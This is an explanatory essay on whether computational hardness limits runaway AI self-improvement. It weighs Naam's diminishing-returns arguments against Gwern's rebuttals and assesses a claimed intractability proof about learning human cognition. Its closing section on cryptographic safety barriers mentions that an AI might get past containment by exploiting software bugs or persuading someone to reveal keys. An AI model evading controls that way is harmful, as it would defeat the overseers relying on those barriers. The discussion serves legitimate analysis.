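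Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing than it did in the 1950s, yet exact calculations are still impractical for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the system's size. If designing intelligence is similar, each AI will struggle to improve on itself, and no runaway growth will follow.

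Naam first published the argument in early 2014. In that version, which Gwern quotes, difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, and an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. One calculation that gives this figure goes as follows:

1. The team has ability 1. A designer of ability x does x units of work in a fixed time.
2. Designing a mind of ability x takes x² units of work.
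3. The AI has ability 2, so it does 2 units of work. That is enough for a mind of ability √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2.

But on these assumptions the team could have designed only a mind of ability 1, so it could never have built the AI. Gwern also points out that an AI can always create an equally capable AI by copying itself.

Naam's updated post gives different figures. To build an AI of ability 2, the team must have done 4 units of work. That AI works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in the same time. This is enough to build an AI of ability √8, or about 2.83, which is about 40% better. The next AI builds one that is 19% better than itself, and the sequence levels off at 4, twice the ability of the first AI.

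The same calculation gives very different ceilings if difficulty grows at another rate:

| Work needed to design a mind of ability x | Ceiling, compared with the first AI |
|---|---|
| x³ | 1.4 times |
| x² | 2 times |
| x^1.5 | 4 times |
| x^1.1 | 1,024 times |
| x | none |

Nobody knows which row is right, and the answer depends on how we measure ability. An early reply, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

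The ceilings also depend on computing power staying fixed. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its ability, but computing power doubles with each generation. The first AI then does 16 units of work instead of 8 and designs a mind of ability 4, which designs one of ability 8, and so on without slowing down.

Examples of diminishing returns in practice may be better evidence than a guessed exponent. Naam points to Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Even so, the time processors take to double in power has stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking, though ten doublings at a constant pace still add up to a thousandfold improvement. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rose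 in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially.

Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues more broadly that computationally hard problems come up so often in natural tasks that they limit any intelligence, just as they limit people. His argument appears in Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*.

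### Testing the chain of premises

Gwern reconstructs the argument for a limit as a chain of claims, which in shortened form are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
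5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even the best AI will make little difference. Gwern agrees that this conclusion follows but considers each premise questionable or false.

The first two claims rest on confusing a problem with its instances. SAT solvers and AlphaFold both do well on many instances of problems that are hard in the worst case. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a formula with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds without undoing a single guess. But such examples show only that many tasks are easy. Solving times grew exponentially for about a fifth of the industrial circuits described earlier, and nobody knows whether designing a better AI is more like those circuits or the planning problem.

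Whether the third claim is true depends on how fast the running time grows. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, extra computing power lets it handle only a few more variables (see the first section). But if it takes n² steps, a million times more power is enough for inputs 1,000 times larger. Gwern replies that better code and specialised hardware can make an agent several orders of magnitude faster. That is a good answer when running time grows polynomially, but it doesn't help much with tasks that require exponential time.

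Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, gives the more general answer that if P differs from NP, this probably limits human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only have to be smarter than people, with heuristics that are still imperfect but better than the ones evolution gave us. They wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. So hardness is compatible with machines that greatly outperform people. The remark doesn't show that much better heuristics exist for the tasks that matter, or how much work it would take to find them.

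Gwern disputes the fourth claim, arguing that a small advantage can decide a competition. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, compared with a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. That gap gives the program an expected score of 94% per game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Every 400 points multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in chess ratings means exponential growth in those odds.

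Gwern also says that a shipping company could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning. This is true only if that much inefficiency remains. Gwern's own example of the near-optimal world tour shows that existing methods can leave almost nothing to gain. How much a better AI gains depends on how far current solutions are from the best possible one, which varies by task.

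Small advantages can also accumulate, as Gwern argues in reply to the fifth claim. An investor who earns 6% a year instead of 5% has about a third more money after 30 years. But rivals may copy a successful strategy, and then the advantage stops growing.

Gwern's broadest example is the human brain. It has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's, and each additional neuron seems to add less than the one before, yet humans transformed the planet. The example shows that diminishing returns can still lead to enormous consequences, but we can't attribute those consequences to neurons alone, since humans also have language and build on what earlier generations learned.

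### What measurements add

Gwern also argues that an AI could acquire more computers or run many copies of itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam disputes how much copies would help. He argues that AI agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that their advantage on harder problems shrinks very quickly as their number grows. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like. His objection doesn't affect Gwern's point that millions of cheap, human-level workers would change society even if none ever solved a harder problem than a person can.

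Naam's recent argument relies more on measurements than on complexity classes. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Part of his evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, and Naam says he could be wrong.

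Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also considers the growth assumptions behind runaway AI improvement poorly supported. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess, in a report on Anthropic, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in progress. The report relies on data that outsiders can't check.

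According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, growth that would reach infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. To choose between these forecasts, researchers need to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, because theorems about NP-hard problems don't give that number.

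### A claimed proof about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades can therefore be only a "decoy".

In one thought experiment, an engineer collects examples of what people do in different situations. Each situation is a string of up to n bits, and in each one a person might show some of the possible behaviours but not others. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a behaviour a person might show more often than random choice would, by at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if a person might show one in four of the possible behaviours, random choice succeeds 25% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, a program that succeeds 25.01% of the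 time is good enough.

The theorem's other conditions also favor the engineer. The examples contain no errors or bias, the engineer can use any learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The engineer needs only a small chance of finding one, but according to the theorem, no polynomial-time method can provide even that.

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone provides random inputs with yes/no labels and promises that one of two things is true: either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. A fast method for the engineer's problem would solve this one as well:

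1. Call the inputs "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and give them to the learning method.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If not, then almost certainly no short program beats guessing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, agrees that this works for a method that can learn from any distribution of examples that a fast program can generate. But human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. The labels in step 1 may have nothing to do with human behaviour, so a method that learns well from human data could fail on them, and the proof would no longer hold.

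Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the same proof to image recognition instead of human behaviour. It would then imply that no machine can efficiently learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks learned to do this years ago. It would even rule out learning whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, even though a formula with at most two variables in each clause is easy to solve.

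Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they made the engineer's task easier than it would be in practice. Guerzhoy replies that they also made the task harder in one respect, by requiring the method to work on distributions that may be nothing like human data.

He also addresses a possible defence, which he finds in the paper and in a public comment by van Rooij, that the proof uses only distributions that a fast program can sample. Guerzhoy answers that these still include distributions whose labels are made with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way designed to be hard to reverse. Nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like this.

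One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and he notes that the training data might include their intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. If someone encrypts messages with a secret key, no learner can predict the results, but neither could another person, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less human-like.

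The theorem is also hard to apply to real AI systems because its standard is so low. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so a program that replies sensibly even 10% of the time does far better than chance. Language models do this routinely. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems don't meet even this standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations. But a system that is wrong in half of all 2ⁿ situations is wrong in exponentially many of them and can still do far better than chance. The theorem is about what happens as n grows, so success at today's sizes can't refute it, but it doesn't establish the size at which learning would fail.

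Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can feasibly be learned from data. It might still be too hard to learn, but proving this would require a precise description of that behaviour.

### What hardness does constrain

If P differs from NP, no AI can guarantee fast, exact answers to every instance of an NP-hard problem. A system designed to find the best possible timetable for any school will sometimes take impractically long or return a timetable that isn't the best. More intelligence can make these cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

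Hardness also limits finding exact optima for large problems. When the best possible method takes about 2ⁿ steps, even a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems than slower ones can, so the third claim in Gwern's chain is right in this case. The faster machine may still do much better if people accept an approximate answer.

Sound cryptography is the clearest limit. Trying every 128-bit key at a billion keys per second would take about 10²² years. A machine a million times faster would still need about 10¹⁶ years, so an AI would have to find a flaw in the cipher, as Claude Mythos Preview did with HAWK. For most ciphers, nobody has proved that no such flaw exists.

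Adams wants to base safety barriers for AI on hard problems, as cryptographers do for encryption, but he concedes that he hasn't worked out how. NP-hardness alone wouldn't be enough, since a barrier needs instances that are hard on average. Encryption could stop an AI from reading certain files, and digital signatures could stop it from forging commands. But an AI that can't work out a key might still exploit a bug in the software or persuade someone to reveal the key. Gwern gives the example of the US National Security Agency, which has avoided having to solve hard mathematical problems by intercepting computers in the mail to plant hardware in them and by tapping private fibre-optic cables.

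Adams is right that hard problems limit people as well as machines, so we can't predict from hardness alone which will do better. For example, determining who would win from a given Go position is probably harder than the problems in NP when the board can be any size. Neither people nor computers can play perfectly, but computers now easily beat the best human players.
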